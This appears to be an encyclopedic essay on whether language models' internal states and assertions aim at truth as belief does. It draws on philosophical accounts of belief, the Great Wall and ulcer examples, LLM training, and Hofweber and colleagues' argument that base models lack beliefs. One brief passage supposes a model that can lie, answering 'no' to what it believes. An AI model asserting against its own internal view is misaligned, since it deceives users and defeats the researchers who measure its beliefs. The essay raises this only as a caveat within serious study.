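# Whether the states and assertions of language models aim at truth, as belief is said to

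## Belief, its rivals, and how language models are trained

To believe something is to take it to be true. People can also imagine it, suppose it for the sake of argument, or wish that it were so. Many philosophers hold that belief differs from these other attitudes because it aims at truth, so a false belief is faulty in a way that a false daydream is not. "Aim" is partly a metaphor here, since people can form beliefs without any purpose in mind.

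The idea that belief aims at truth now bears on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models write fluent answers on almost any subject, and users readily talk about what a model "thinks" or "believes". But developers train them first to predict text, and then to give answers that people rate highly. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether any of a model's internal states or sentences aim at truth, or whether they aim only at likely text, plausibility or human agreement.

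### Two questions with more than one answer

Suppose someone asks a language model whether the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. It is not. NASA's *China's Wall Less Great in View from Space* (2005) includes a description of the view by Alan Bean, an Apollo 12 astronaut, who saw a beautiful sphere, mostly white, with no man-made object visible. The article adds that the unaided eye generally cannot make out the Wall even from low Earth orbit, because its material has about the same colour and texture as the land around it. The story that it is visible from the Moon dates back to at least 1938, three decades before anyone could check it. When China's own astronaut, Yang Liwei, reported that he had not seen the Wall from orbit, there was talk of rewriting the textbooks that said it was visible. So a good deal of writing has the answer wrong, as would many people who have never looked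 into the matter.

The experts are right about the Wall, but for most of the twentieth century they were wrong about what causes stomach ulcers. According to the Nobel Assembly (2005), stress and lifestyle were considered the major causes in 1982. That year Barry Marshall and Robin Warren, two doctors in Perth, Australia, studied biopsies from 100 patients and found a bacterium, *Helicobacter pylori*, in almost everyone who had an ulcer. Doctors now think it causes more than 90% of ulcers in the duodenum, the first part of the gut below the stomach, and up to 80% of those in the stomach itself.

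Van Der Weyden, Armstrong and Gregory (2005), in *The 2005 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine*, recall that specialists saw stomach acid as the main cause of ulcers, under the dictum "no acid — no ulcer", and treated stress, smoking and social status as associated factors that worked through acid or through the resistance of the stomach lining. Hardly anyone considered infection. The usual summary, that experts blamed stress, is therefore a little too simple, though it can serve as shorthand if one remembers the role of acid.

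Suppose we put the ulcer question to a language model trained only on text written before the end of 1982. Such a model is plausible, since *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents a real "vintage" model trained only on text from before 1931.

What would count as a good answer from it depends on what its states follow. A state, for this purpose, is any condition inside a person or a machine that settles how they answer a question. A state is *truth-tracking* if it in fact varies with what is true over some range of cases. It is *consensus-tracking* if it varies with what people agree on, whether or not they are right; the people may be the public, the experts, or the raters whom a company hires. It is *text-tracking* if it varies with how a text of the given kind would continue. On the two questions the answers come apart like this:

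| What the state tracks | Is the Great Wall visible from the Moon? | What mainly causes stomach ulcers? (asked in 1982) |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | No | Infection with a bacterium |
| Public consensus | Yes | Stress |
| Expert consensus | No | Excess acid, with stress, diet and smoking |
| Text | Yes in a list of amazing facts, no in a list of popular myths | Stress in a magazine, acid in a textbook, almost never infection |

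The entries for the public are partly inferred. The entry for the Wall is based on the assumption that the myth is as common as its fame suggests. For ulcers, the nearest evidence dates from after 1982. The CDC's *Knowledge About Causes of Peptic Ulcer Disease* (1997) reports a postal survey of 2,512 American adults, who could agree with more than one cause. About 60% agreed that too much stress causes ulcers and 27% that a bacterial infection does, fourteen years after the first published report of the bacterium. Surveys of primary-care doctors and stomach specialists in 1994 and 1996 had found that about 90% named the bacterium as the primary cause. By then the public and expert consensus differed, whereas in 1982 neither group had the right answer.

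Most questions don't help tell these kinds of state apart. The correct answer to "What is the capital of France?" is also the one that the public, the experts and almost any text would give, so a model that answers "Paris" could be following any of them. Even on the Wall question, expert opinion matches the truth. The ulcer question separates the two, but someone who only read could hardly have found the correct answer. Van Der Weyden and colleagues mention that doctors had noted spiral organisms in the stomach lining on and off for at least a hundred years, without any clear clinical pattern. Marshall and Warren got further because they had fresh tissue and culture plates, whereas a model with only the books of 1982 would have had just the scattered reports.

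### One content, several attitudes

The Wall also shows what philosophers mean by an *attitude*. Several people may have in mind the content "the Great Wall is visible from the Moon", which is either true or false. A schoolchild who has read it in a textbook believes it. A novelist may imagine it while writing a scene set on the Moon, and a physics teacher may suppose it in order to ask the class how wide the Wall would have to be. A tourism official may want it to be true. A quizmaster whose answer card has "yes" on it may accept it for the evening and award points for it, while knowing that the card is wrong. These different ways of holding the same content are attitudes.

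A schoolchild who believes that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon has made a mistake if it isn't, but someone who merely imagines or wishes that it were has not. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Aim of Belief* similarly notes that there is nothing defective in imagining that snow is black, but a belief that snow is black is defective. People can also take up and drop a supposition whenever they please, regardless of the evidence, and they seem unable to do that with a belief. Nobody can come to believe that the Wall is visible from the Moon just because someone has offered a prize for believing it. If an official wishes the Wall were visible from the Moon and it isn't, the wish is unfulfilled, and the Wall would have to change to fulfil it.

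Knowledge is more closely tied to truth than belief is. Nobody can know that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon, because it isn't, but many people can believe it. Belief falls between knowledge, which must be true, and imagination, which can be false without being mistaken.

Someone who accepts a claim for a purpose, or keeps up a pretence, acts much as a believer would. An onlooker who saw only the scoring could not tell whether the quizmaster believed the card. A chatbot's users have the same difficulty, because they see only what it writes. If it answers "yes" about the Wall, it might hold the false claim in something like the way the schoolchild does, or it might be giving the answer that the occasion calls for.

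### From predicting text to answering questions

A language model is an artificial neural network, a program that passes numbers through many layers of simple connected units. Its *parameters*, or weights, are the strengths of the connections. Training sets them, and they ordinarily stay fixed while people use the model. Its *activations* are the values that the units take on while the network processes a particular input, so they change with every new piece of text. Roughly speaking, the parameters contain what the network has learned, and the activations reflect how it is processing the current sentence. Researchers who look for something like a belief about the Wall inside a model usually look at the activations.

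Text enters the network as *tokens*, which are whole words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe the central task, *next-token prediction*, as computing the probability of each possible next token given the ones before it:

P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

After "To be or not to", the network might give the token "be" the highest probability. After "The Great Wall of China is visible from the", it would spread the probability over "Moon", "space" and many others. To produce a whole answer, the program picks one token, either the most probable or one drawn at random in proportion to the probabilities. It then adds that token to the text and runs the network again on the longer text.

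Earlier words can greatly change the probabilities a model gives for the next token. Nearly all current models are transformers, in which each token's activations take in information from other tokens, weighted by relevance. This mechanism, called attention, lets a network connect "it" with "class" in "The student chose the class because it was easy". It also lets a heading such as "Common myths about China", ten lines further up, alter the probabilities at the end of the sentence about the Wall.

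Developers set the parameters in two broad stages. In *pretraining*, they run the network over text, often trillions of words, from websites, books, articles and computer code. At each position, the training program compares the network's probabilities with the token that actually comes next and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more probable. The program therefore always corrects the network toward what somebody wrote. The result is a *base model*, which continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. Asked whether the Wall is visible from the Moon, a base model might answer, or it might add more quiz questions.

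*Post-training* turns this text predictor into an assistant. Developers first train the model further on selected prompts paired with good responses, from which it learns the form of a conversation. They then train it using people's judgements, and the best-known method is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. People rank several answers to the same prompt, developers typically train a second model to predict those rankings, and a training program adjusts the language model's parameters to make answers with a high predicted rank more probable. For some tasks, developers can also reward answers that a program has checked, such as the result of a sum or code that has to run.

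The vintage model went through the same sequence on a small scale. Willison (2026), a software developer who wrote about its release, reports that it has 13 billion parameters and was pretrained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. Its makers then built a chat version from pairs of instructions and responses extracted from old reference works. These works included etiquette manuals, encyclopedias and letter-writing guides, according to *talkie 1930 13b base hf*, a page on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Finally, they used reinforcement learning, with another language model as the judge instead of human raters.

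That last detail matters for the imagined model of 1982. Raters who knew about *Helicobacter pylori* would prefer answers that mention it, and the model could learn from their preferences something that wasn't in its books. So the raters in the example must be people of 1982 too.

### Following the truth and having truth as a job

Whether a state tracks truth depends on how it in fact varies, whatever the state is for. A state is *truth-directed* if its job, or its standard of correctness, is to be true. A *standard of correctness* is what a state must achieve to avoid being defective as a state of its kind, so a truth-directed state is defective if it is false. A state can have either property without the other.

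The mercury in a thermometer rises and falls with the temperature, within the instrument's range. It also has the job of indicating the temperature, because the thermometer's makers gave it that job when they marked a scale on the glass. The volume of a drop of mercury on a laboratory bench tracks the temperature just as reliably. But tracking the temperature isn't the drop's job, so nothing it does counts as getting the temperature wrong.

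A stopped clock is the reverse case. Its hands no longer vary with the time, but their function is still to show it, which is why people call the clock broken. The hands are still right twice a day, so a single correct answer is poor evidence of tracking, for clocks and for anything else.

Testimony can fail even when nothing is wrong with the witness. Suppose an honest, careful woman with good eyesight, who is generally a reliable observer, testifies that a car was blue, when it was a green car that looked blue under an odd street lamp. Her testimony has still failed by its own standard, because testimony is supposed to be true, and the court will want to correct it. If an actor spoke the same words on a stage, there would be nothing to correct.

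Millière and Buckner explain why such cases need a notion of function. If a state meant whatever caused it, it could never be in error, because every cause would count as a correct one. Error becomes possible when the state has the function of registering something, and that function can come from natural selection, learning or, for some artificial systems, a designer's intentions.

Like the witness, the doctors of 1982 were wrong but still had beliefs. They thought that acid and stress caused ulcers. Likewise, if the imagined model answers "stress", its error does not show that it lacks a truth-directed state, and a present-day model's correct "no" about the Wall does not show that it has one. If the model of 1982 has a state whose job is to be true, that state is defective when it yields "stress", however well the answer fits everything in the model's books. If the state's job is only to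 match how a magazine article of 1982 would continue, "stress" is exactly right.

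## What philosophers mean by saying that belief aims at truth

Doctors in 1982 who believed that acid and stress caused ulcers had a defective belief simply because it was false, but a novelist could have invented the same story without making a mistake. Philosophers mostly agree about cases like this but disagree about what feature of belief explains them, and they use the phrase "belief aims at truth" for several incompatible explanations.

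### Williams and the attempt to believe at will

Bernard Williams, a British philosopher, coined the phrase in "Deciding to Believe" (1973), an essay about whether people can choose their beliefs. He began with five features of belief and, according to *Believing Against the Evidence*, offered the phrase only as a rough summary of one of them. Harvard's *Doxastic Voluntarism, Pt. 1* (2011), a course handout, lists the five along these lines:

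- Beliefs aim at truth. Williams meant that people can assess a belief as true or false, that to believe something is to believe that it is true, and that "I believe it's raining" is a qualified way of claiming that it is raining.
- The most straightforward way to express a belief is to assert it.
- Asserting something is neither necessary nor sufficient for believing it, because people can keep quiet and can lie.
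- Beliefs can rest on evidence, in the sense that someone holds the belief because of the evidence.
- Beliefs explain actions. If we know what a woman wants and what she believes, we can work out what she will do, and from her wants and her actions we can work out what she believes.

Williams thought the ability to lie mattered to whether something has beliefs. He imagined a machine whose states can be true or false, lead to assertions and rest on evidence, but which has no will and so cannot choose to assert anything insincerely. He thought people would be willing to say that the machine had something like knowledge, but not that it had beliefs.

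Williams compared choosing one's beliefs to blushing at will. Nobody can blush at will, but that is a fact about human bodies, and we can imagine a person who could. He thought that the inability to believe at will follows from what a belief is. *Descartes and the Voluntariness of Belief* (2002) quotes his remark that beliefs are "things which we, as it were, find we have", though we can decide whether to express them.

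Suppose a nervous speaker could come to believe that her audience likes her just by deciding to. She would know that she could do this whether or not the audience liked her. But a belief purports to represent how things are, so beforehand she could hardly think of the state she was about to produce as a belief. If she went ahead anyway, she would then have to regard the state as something she takes to be true, while knowing that she got it by a decision that ignored the truth. Williams held that she cannot do both in full awareness. So she would have to think that each belief she had acquired at will had come about in some other way, and it is hard to see how she could then know that she had the power at all.

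There are gaps in this, several of which the Harvard handout identifies. The words "whether or not it is true" may describe the speaker's decision or the belief itself. Perhaps nobody can hold a belief while regarding it as indifferent to the truth. But a decision that takes no account of the truth might still, for all Williams has shown, leave her with an ordinary belief. His argument also has little force against someone who claims a smaller power, that of choosing what to believe when the evidence is evenly balanced. And people know that they can forget things, although nobody can know of a particular fact that he has forgotten it and still forgets it. So the speaker might know about her power without being able to catch herself using it. (Forgetting isn't something people do on purpose, which weakens the comparison.)

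Buckareff reports that philosophers widely regard Williams's argument as a failure, though he thinks Williams was partly right. Bennett, in *Why is Belief Involuntary?*, found the idea of voluntary belief "chokingly unswallowable" and looked for a better explanation of why it is impossible. The puzzle is why people can't simply decide to believe something, when everyone agrees that they can get themselves to believe things indirectly. Pascal recommended going to mass and keeping company with believers, and hypnosis might work too.

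### Taking something to be true, and acting on it

Williams's explanation of the phrase doesn't help much with that puzzle, because most of it also applies to imagination. The content of a daydream can be true or false, and to imagine that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon is to imagine that it is true that it's visible. In *Doxastic Deliberation*, Shah and Velleman (2005) distinguish attitudes in which we treat the content as something to be made true, such as wanting and wishing, from those in which we treat it as already true, such as believing, supposing and imagining. They call the second kind *acceptance* and ask what makes an acceptance a belief.

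Some philosophers answer that the difference lies in what a person does with the content, and that truth plays no further role. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls these views minimalist. On a minimalist view, the slogan means little more than that to believe that p (where p is any statement) is to take p to be true, which is to be ready to reason and act on it. Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher, compared beliefs to maps by which people steer. A man who wants to stay dry and believes that it's raining takes an umbrella, which makes sense if the belief is true. This account includes neither a goal of truth nor a duty to believe what is true. In Hamid Vahid's slightly different version, people take an assumption to be true for the sake of something else, such as an argument, but take a belief to be true for its own sake.

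The philosopher David Velleman thinks that guiding action cannot distinguish belief from other mental states, because imagining and supposing guide action too. His main example is a child who pretends to be an elephant. O'Brien (2005), in *Imagination and the motivational view of belief*, quotes his description, in which the child imagines weighing a ton and having floppy ears and then waits to see how he is disposed to behave. When the child wants a drink in the game, he moves his arm, which he pretends is a trunk, toward a chair, which he pretends is a pail of water.

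Velleman rejected the more sober explanation that the child believes elephants drink that way and wants to look like one, according to Harvard's *Truth as the Constitutive Aim of Belief* (2011), another handout from the same course. He thought it made the child "depressingly unchildlike", someone who puts on an act and never enters into the game. He also thought it got development backwards, since children are better than adults at pretending but worse at telling fact from fiction. One of his adult examples, from David Hume, is a man in a metal cage high above the ground who knows that the cage is secure but clings to the bars because he imagines that he is falling.

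O'Brien replies that imagining moves the child only with the help of beliefs. Without beliefs about his own arm and about a chair close enough to reach, he would not act. She adds that someone who came to believe she was an elephant would behave quite differently from someone who imagined it, and would try to resign from her job, break the news to her family and buy a new bed. Van Leeuwen similarly argues in *The Motivational Role of Belief* that beliefs determine whether and when one acts on what one imagines. The dispute continues. *Pretence, imagination and the motivation of (social and collective) action* (2026) argues that this dependence on beliefs remains a problem for every recent view on which imagining motivates, and proposes revising the account of motivation itself.

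O'Brien seems to be right on the narrow point. The quizmaster with the wrong answer card awards points just as a believer would, but he wouldn't bet his savings on the card's answer, and his behaviour outside the quiz would soon show that he doesn't believe it. Similarly, people who imagine a bear on the table do not run. Velleman's explanation is that their belief that there's no bear counteracts the imagining. But if beliefs regularly override imaginings, the two already differ in how they guide action.

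This doesn't quite prove the minimalist right. O'Brien suspects that some states more primitive than belief could guide action in the same way, without anyone regarding anything as true. One obvious repair, which *Aiming at Truth* brings up, is to appeal to both what a belief does and how people form it, because assumptions and imaginings do not respond to evidence as beliefs do. Minimalists can accept the repair, but it brings them close to philosophers who think that belief's aim consists entirely in its response to evidence.

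### Truth as what regulates belief

Shah and Velleman say that belief is acceptance "regulated for truth", meaning that people form, revise and give up beliefs in response to evidence and reasoning. Someone who believes that a suspect is innocent ought to become less confident if his fingerprint is found on the safe, whereas someone who only assumes it for the sake of argument can keep the assumption for as long as the argument needs it.

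On the *teleological* reading, this regulation is what makes the state a belief. In Velleman's earlier version, to believe p is to accept p with the aim of accepting it only if it is true. A person can have that aim as an intention, as a juror does when she tries to work out who was driving. More often, a system inside the person regulates her acceptances without her noticing, because natural selection, upbringing or both have given it the job of keeping them true. Velleman needed both kinds of aim because most beliefs, such as the belief that there is a bus in front of you, come from perception and similar processes, without any intention to find the truth.

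Asbjørn Steglich-Petersen, who also defends this reading, treats the intention as central. He compares believing with concealing. Putting a key under a mat counts as concealing it only if the person aims to keep others from finding it. Similarly, to believe p in the full sense is to accept it with the purpose of getting right whether p is true. Sullivan-Bissett's *Aims and Exclusivity* describes how Steglich-Petersen extends this account to beliefs that people form automatically, where mechanisms that regulate for truth act as a "subintentional surrogate" for the intention.

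The teleological reading is attractive because intentions and biological functions look like things a scientist could study. But Steglich-Petersen admits in *Transparence, Doxastic Norms, and the Aim of Belief* (2014) that it has proved extremely difficult to find a theory of belief that both fits a scientific account and explains the norms of belief.

The Harvard handout also takes two cases from Rosen that are awkward for Velleman's account. Suppose a history teacher tells a pupil to imagine the Battle of Waterloo as accurately as possible. The pupil intends to imagine only what is true, but doesn't thereby believe it. A defender of Velleman could answer that the pupil is only forming mental pictures and doesn't accept anything. Or suppose that a world like ours sprang into existence fifteen years ago, so that nothing had designed the minds in it. Its inhabitants seem to have beliefs, but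 the defender has to say that they don't, which is hard to accept.

Other cases concern beliefs produced by biased processes. Evolution or education may have made people too quick to believe that a predator is near or that they are popular. Velleman replied that a belief can still aim at truth when some mechanisms tend to make it false, as long as truth-seeking mechanisms also regulate it. For example, people who overestimate their popularity eventually notice evidence against it, such as nobody coming to their party.

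Owens (2003), in *Does belief have an aim?*, objected that the supposed aim of belief doesn't behave like an aim. He compared believing with guessing, which does have truth as its purpose. Someone who doesn't care whether her answer is right isn't guessing, and a false guess has failed. In his example, a quizmaster offers a contestant a million dollars for the right answer to whether the Earth has more than 7 billion inhabitants. She has no idea, and she is certain to lose if she doesn't answer, so it is sensible for her to guess "yes", but it would not be reasonable for her to believe that the answer is yes.

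If believing were purposive too, we might explain the difference by saying that the believer cares more than the guesser about avoiding error. Owens thinks this is hopeless. Any sane person would rather have even one chance in a thousand of winning a million dollars than avoid a false belief about world population. Yet a rational person who is offered the million for a correct belief stays agnostic. And if avoiding error were the believer's only purpose, she could achieve it perfectly by believing nothing. So she must have some other interest in forming beliefs, and we should expect her to trade the two off as she does with ordinary aims, but she doesn't seem able to. A guesser can also decide that she has thought long enough and that it is time to guess, whereas nobody can decide that it is time to believe.

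Steglich-Petersen replies that people do weigh the aim of belief against other aims. Conor McHugh denies that evidence has as exclusive a role in forming beliefs as Owens claims. Shah and Velleman point out that a guess is an act and a belief is a state, so it's no surprise that people can choose when to guess but not when to believe. That explains the difference in timing but doesn't answer the million-dollar example. The objection is much weaker against the version based on mechanisms, because a heart can have the function of pumping blood without weighing pumping against anything else.

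### Wishful thinking and Shah's dilemma

A man with a persistent cough wants to be healthy, and so comes to believe that he is. A mother deceives herself about the money that goes missing whenever her son visits, and finds a new explanation every time. If beliefs by nature respond to evidence, it is unclear how these can be beliefs. One answer is that they aren't, and that the mother is pretending to herself. But then the pretence would have to guide all her conduct as a belief would, which O'Brien and Van Leeuwen doubt. Velleman's point about biased machinery is more convincing, because the mother must still respond to evidence to some extent, or she wouldn't need the explanations.

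Nishi Shah, Velleman's co-author, thinks that this answer gets the teleologist into trouble elsewhere. When a president claims that a country is harbouring weapons of mass destruction, a listener who asks "Should I believe that?" turns at once to whether the country has the weapons. Philosophers use the term *transparency* for the way the question whether to believe p gives way to the question whether p. In *How Truth Governs Belief*, Shah (2003) stresses that there is no step in between. The listener doesn't reason that the weapons exist, that it is good to believe truths, and that she should therefore believe that the weapons exist. Supposing is different, because the existence of the weapons doesn't settle whether to suppose, for the sake of argument, that they exist.

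The teleologist has to say how strictly evidence regulates belief, but no single degree of strictness explains both wishful thinking and deliberation. If wishes can have some influence too, the man with the cough really does believe that he's healthy. But then, when he asks himself whether to believe it, he ought to be able to count his peace of mind as a consideration, and he can't. If only evidence can have any influence, we can explain why he can't, but we have to deny that wishful thinking ever produces beliefs.

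Steglich-Petersen answers that belief in general is only loosely regulated for truth, but that a person who deliberates adopts truth as her own aim. Owens's objection then applies again, because an aim that a person has adopted doesn't normally exclude all her others. *Debunking Doxastic Transparency* turns this into a dilemma. If the believer cannot weigh the aim against her other aims, it is not properly an aim. If she can, it's hard to see why a large reward shouldn't count when she deliberates. Sullivan-Bissett and Bortolotti, in *Fictional Persuasion, Transparency, and the Aim of Belief*, add that people form beliefs from reading fiction, which is a problem even for loose regulation.

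### Truth as a norm

Shah's own solution, which Velleman came to share, is that the concept of belief includes a standard of correctness as well as regulation. Velleman had once tried to derive the standard from the regulation. He gave that up because of Shah's objection that how an attitude ought to turn out need not depend on how anything regulates it. On the *normative* reading, which Ralph Wedgwood and Paul Boghossian also defend, "aim" is a metaphor for this standard:

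(C) A belief that p is correct if and only if p is true.

The claim is that the standard applies to all beliefs, including the many incorrect ones, as the rules of chess apply to a player who moves a rook diagonally but not to a toddler who pushes the pieces around. Shah uses this standard to explain transparency. Anyone who asks herself whether to *believe* p is using the concept of belief, so she is already considering an attitude that is correct only if p is true, and only evidence about p can help her. The man with the cough never asked himself the question, so his wishes could influence his belief. Critics reply that it is suspicious for a norm to have this much power over people. Most of us can recognise that we ought to exercise more and still not do it, so Shah needs to explain why the truth norm always moves us.

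Wedgwood argues that a standard of correctness must be part of what a belief is, because necessarily all true beliefs are correct and all false ones are incorrect. This doesn't follow, because something can be necessarily true of a thing without being part of what that thing is. Socrates, for example, is necessarily a member of the set that contains only Socrates, but being a member of that set is no part of what it is to be Socrates.

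It is also hard to state the norm as an instruction. The obvious attempt is:

(1) For any person S and any proposition p, S ought to believe p if and only if p is true.

This implies that everybody ought to believe every truth, including the number of hairs on each dog in Lisbon. For some truths, (1) is also impossible to follow. Let q be the proposition "It is raining and nobody believes that it is raining", and suppose that q is true. By (1), Ann ought to believe q. To believe q, she has to believe that it is raining. But then somebody believes that it is raining, so q is false. Ann therefore can't believe q while it is true, as (1) requires. Most philosophers accept that a person ought to do something only if she can do it.

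Krister Bykvist and Anandi Hattiangadi tried several repairs. One is to keep half of the biconditional:

(2) If S ought to believe p, then p is true.

Ann is now safe, but (2) requires nothing of anyone. When p is false, it follows only that S has no duty to believe p, and having no duty to do something is quite different from having a duty not to do it. Another repair puts the whole biconditional inside the "ought":

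(3) S ought to bring it about that she believes p if and only if p is true.

This doesn't yield a ban on false beliefs either. A woman who wrongly believes that the door is shut could comply by shutting the door. She would also still be in breach over every dog in Lisbon. Daniel Whiting proposes a permission instead:

(4) S may believe p if and only if p is true.

Under (4), people no longer have to believe every truth. (4) doesn't require Ann to do the impossible, but her case is still odd, because she is permitted to believe q and would lose that permission if she did.

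Bykvist and Hattiangadi take the failures as a sign that belief may not be normative at all. That seems hasty. The failures don't affect (C), which is a standard only for beliefs that people have, and some normativists now say that truth makes a belief good, without appealing to duties.

Kathrin Glüer and Åsa Wikforss object, more basically, that a truth norm cannot guide anyone. To obey "believe only what is true", a person must first form a view on what is true, and by then the norm only requires her to keep believing what she already believes. Normativists answer that the norm guides indirectly, through rules about evidence. Critics also object that people form most beliefs automatically, and that it makes no sense to hold someone to a norm for something she cannot control. Normativists can reply that some norms concern how things ought to be and do not order anyone to do anything, as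 when we say that a clock ought to show the right time although it cannot follow instructions.

Papineau (2013), in *There Are No Norms of Belief*, denies that belief has any special norm. He accepts that there are valid prescriptions about what to believe, but thinks they always come from general considerations such as moral or personal value. On this view, the doctors' mistake was presumably bad because of what it did to their patients, and a false belief about the dogs in Lisbon, which harms nobody, may have nothing wrong with it except that it is false. A normativist would say that being false is itself a fault in a belief, even a harmless one.

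### Knowledge instead of truth

Suppose a doctor in 1982 dreamed that bacteria cause ulcers and believed it for that reason. Her belief was correct by (C), but Timothy Williamson, an Oxford philosopher, would call it "botched knowing". He thinks that to believe something is roughly to treat it as if one knew it, so belief aims at knowledge, and a belief that is true only by luck falls short of that aim.

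The dreaming doctor doesn't prove Williamson's point, because her belief was also irrational, and that may be all that is wrong with it. In a cleaner case of his, John sees a zebra in a zoo and believes that it is a zebra. Unknown to him, the owners have replaced most of the other animals with disguised farm animals. His belief is true and perfectly reasonable, but he doesn't know that the animal is a zebra, and Williamson thinks he needs an excuse for believing it. Opponents answer that, if anything needs correcting, it is John's background belief about the other animals.

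Velleman argues that if belief aimed at knowledge, we couldn't say why even an unjustified true belief is correct. Owens grants that a knowledge aim might explain why a reasonable belief takes more evidence than a reasonable guess. But knowing something requires believing it reasonably, so we would have to know how much evidence a reasonable belief takes before the knowledge aim could help us. Nobody can know a falsehood, so false beliefs fail whether belief aims at truth or at knowledge, and the two views differ only on beliefs that are true by luck.

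### What each reading would require of a system

Natural selection comes into some of these accounts, but nothing else in them restricts belief to living things.

| Reading | What any system would need in order to believe p | What that would mean for a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Teleological, by intention | The purpose of accepting p only if p is true, and control over whether it accepts p | A goal of getting p right that settles whether the model accepts p |
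| Teleological, by mechanism | A mechanism with the job of adding, keeping and dropping p according to whether p is true | Internal states that change with evidence about p, and grounds for saying that training gave them that job |
| Normative | A state that is incorrect if p is false, whatever its other uses; to deliberate about what to believe, also the concept of belief | Grounds for calling a false state a mistake in its own right, apart from any inconvenience to users |
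| Minimalist | A disposition to treat p as true in reasoning and action | Reliance on p across many tasks, beyond writing a sentence that expresses it |
| Knowledge aim | A state that falls short, even when p is true, if the system does not know p | Grounds for faulting a true state that the model reached by luck |

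## The argument that a text predictor has no beliefs, and the replies

Pretraining teaches a model to predict text, and nothing in it checks whether the text is true. The philosopher Thomas Hofweber and the computer scientists Peter Hase, Elias Stengel-Eskin and Mohit Bansal argue from this that a base model has no beliefs. They grant that it has internal states that represent things, and perhaps even a world model, which is an internal picture of how things are that the network can use in many contexts. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein go through theories that explain representation by information, causes, structure or function, and argue that language models meet key conditions of each. So the dispute is less about whether the model represents things than about whether its representations are supposed to be true.

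### From the training objective to the missing belief

The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A belief has truth as its standard of correctness. A state that is not at fault when it is false is some other kind of state.
2. The standard of an internal state depends on its function, which is what it is supposed to do, as opposed to what it happens to do when circumstances are favourable.
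3. Pretraining gives a model's internal states the function of helping to predict text like the text in the training data.
4. So these states are correct when they help to predict text, whether or not what they represent is true.
5. Therefore a model with no training beyond pretraining has no beliefs.

Premise 1 is the normative reading of the idea that belief aims at truth, so anyone who doesn't accept that reading can reject the argument at that step. Premise 2 explains why a thermometer can be wrong about the temperature while a drop of mercury on a bench can't.

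Suppose a base model is completing a list headed "Amazing facts about China". It has a state that represents the Great Wall as visible from the Moon, which leads it to predict the word "Moon", and that is the word the list's writer used. According to premise 4, the state has done its job perfectly. But a reader who came to believe from the same list that the Wall is visible from the Moon would have made a mistake.

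Perhaps the model represents only that the writer *thinks* the Wall is visible, which is true. This doesn't affect the argument, because what makes the state correct would still be that it helped with the prediction, not that it was true.

Hofweber and his colleagues reason in the same way about consistency. People ought not to believe both that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon and that it isn't. But a base model learns from text that often contradicts itself, and it might predict that text less well if it made its internal states consistent. People's evidence conflicts too, but the world it is about contains no contradictions, so people have a reason to be consistent that a base model lacks.

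### Three ways for a model to qualify

The paper doesn't extend the conclusion to every language model. It holds that a model's states could come to have truth as their standard in at least three ways.

A language model can acquire the function of producing true text through fine-tuning, which is further training after pretraining, if developers fine-tune it properly for truthfulness. Its internal states can share that function if they are also connected in the right way to the text it produces. Proponents of this reply concede that reinforcement learning from human feedback, a form of post-training, may connect a model only to what the raters believe to be true.

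Perception could also give a model's states the aim of truth. Developers can connect a model to a camera, so that what is in front of the lens affects its internal states much as what people see affects theirs. If the job of perception is to show things as they are, the states that depend on it can inherit that job. Critics often say that language models lack "grounding", meaning that their words aren't about anything in the world. Hofweber and his colleagues set that complaint aside and ask whether states that already represent something respond to how it really is. Eyes, like cameras, give access only to how things look, so that limit isn't a special objection to models.

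The remaining possibility is that training on text alone might be enough. If developers choose the text because it is true, and training on true text is part of what the model is for, then the model's states arguably have the function of being true. Training on text that merely happens to be true isn't enough.

This last possibility has an odd consequence. Suppose one company trains a model on a collection of reference books because the books' editors have checked every sentence, and another trains a model on the same collection because it was cheap. Both start from the same network, feed it the books in the same order and end up with the same parameters. The two models will give the same answer to every question, yet the first might have beliefs while the second would not.

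A defender can reply that functions often depend on history in this way. A genuine banknote and an unauthorized copy printed on the same press differ only in their history, and only the genuine one is money. This reply is consistent, but it implies that no experiment on the finished model could show whether it has beliefs. It also faces a problem like the one Velleman had with a hypothetical world that sprang into existence fifteen years ago.

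The purpose of a model can also differ from the purpose of the states inside it. A company may build a model to give true answers, but many of the model's states will do other jobs, such as tracking whether the subject of a sentence is plural. Hofweber and his colleagues admit that it's unclear exactly what a state needs in order to have truth as its standard. They conclude that base models generally lack beliefs, but that fine-tuned models, models with perception and models trained on text chosen for its truth "might well have beliefs". Nearly every chatbot in wide use has gone through post-training and many accept images, so the negative conclusion applies mainly to models that few people outside research use.

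### A number for how strongly a model believes something

If a model does have beliefs, it should hold some of them more strongly than others. Philosophers call the strength of a belief a *credence* and usually express it as a number between 0 and 1. A language model assigns probabilities to tokens, and a token isn't something anyone can believe. To get from one to the other, Hofweber and his colleagues look at how the model would answer the question "Is it the case that p?" They add up the probabilities of all the answers that agree, such as "yes", "yeah" and "indeed", and call the total as(p). They do the same for the answers that disagree and call that total ds(p). The credence is then:

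cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p))

Suppose we ask a model whether the Great Wall is visible from the Moon, and it gives a total probability of 0.3 to affirmative answers, 0.1 to negative ones and 0.6 to remarks such as "Many tourists wonder about this." Its credence that the Wall is visible is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1), or 0.75. The formula leaves out the evasive remarks because a model can make them whatever its view of the Wall.

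The formula also gives a number for a base model, which by the authors' own argument has no beliefs. The number by itself therefore shows only how much a model leans towards "yes" when it isn't avoiding the question. To treat it as the strength of a belief, we need a separate reason to think that the model has one. The authors add that the method wouldn't work for a model that can lie, since such a model could say "no" to something it believes. So the formula works best on models that can't lie, and Bernard Williams would have denied that those models have beliefs.

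### Structure and contact with the world

Hernandez Flowerman, a philosopher at Bentley University, argues more sweepingly that language models, given their structure, cannot have beliefs or attitudes such as intentions if either of two views about the norms of belief is right. The first, held by what she calls mere constitutivists, is that there may be a norm of belief, but only in a trivial or purely conceptual sense. The second, held by normativists, is that the norm amounts to more than that. The third group in her division denies that belief has any norms, and Papineau comes close to this view.

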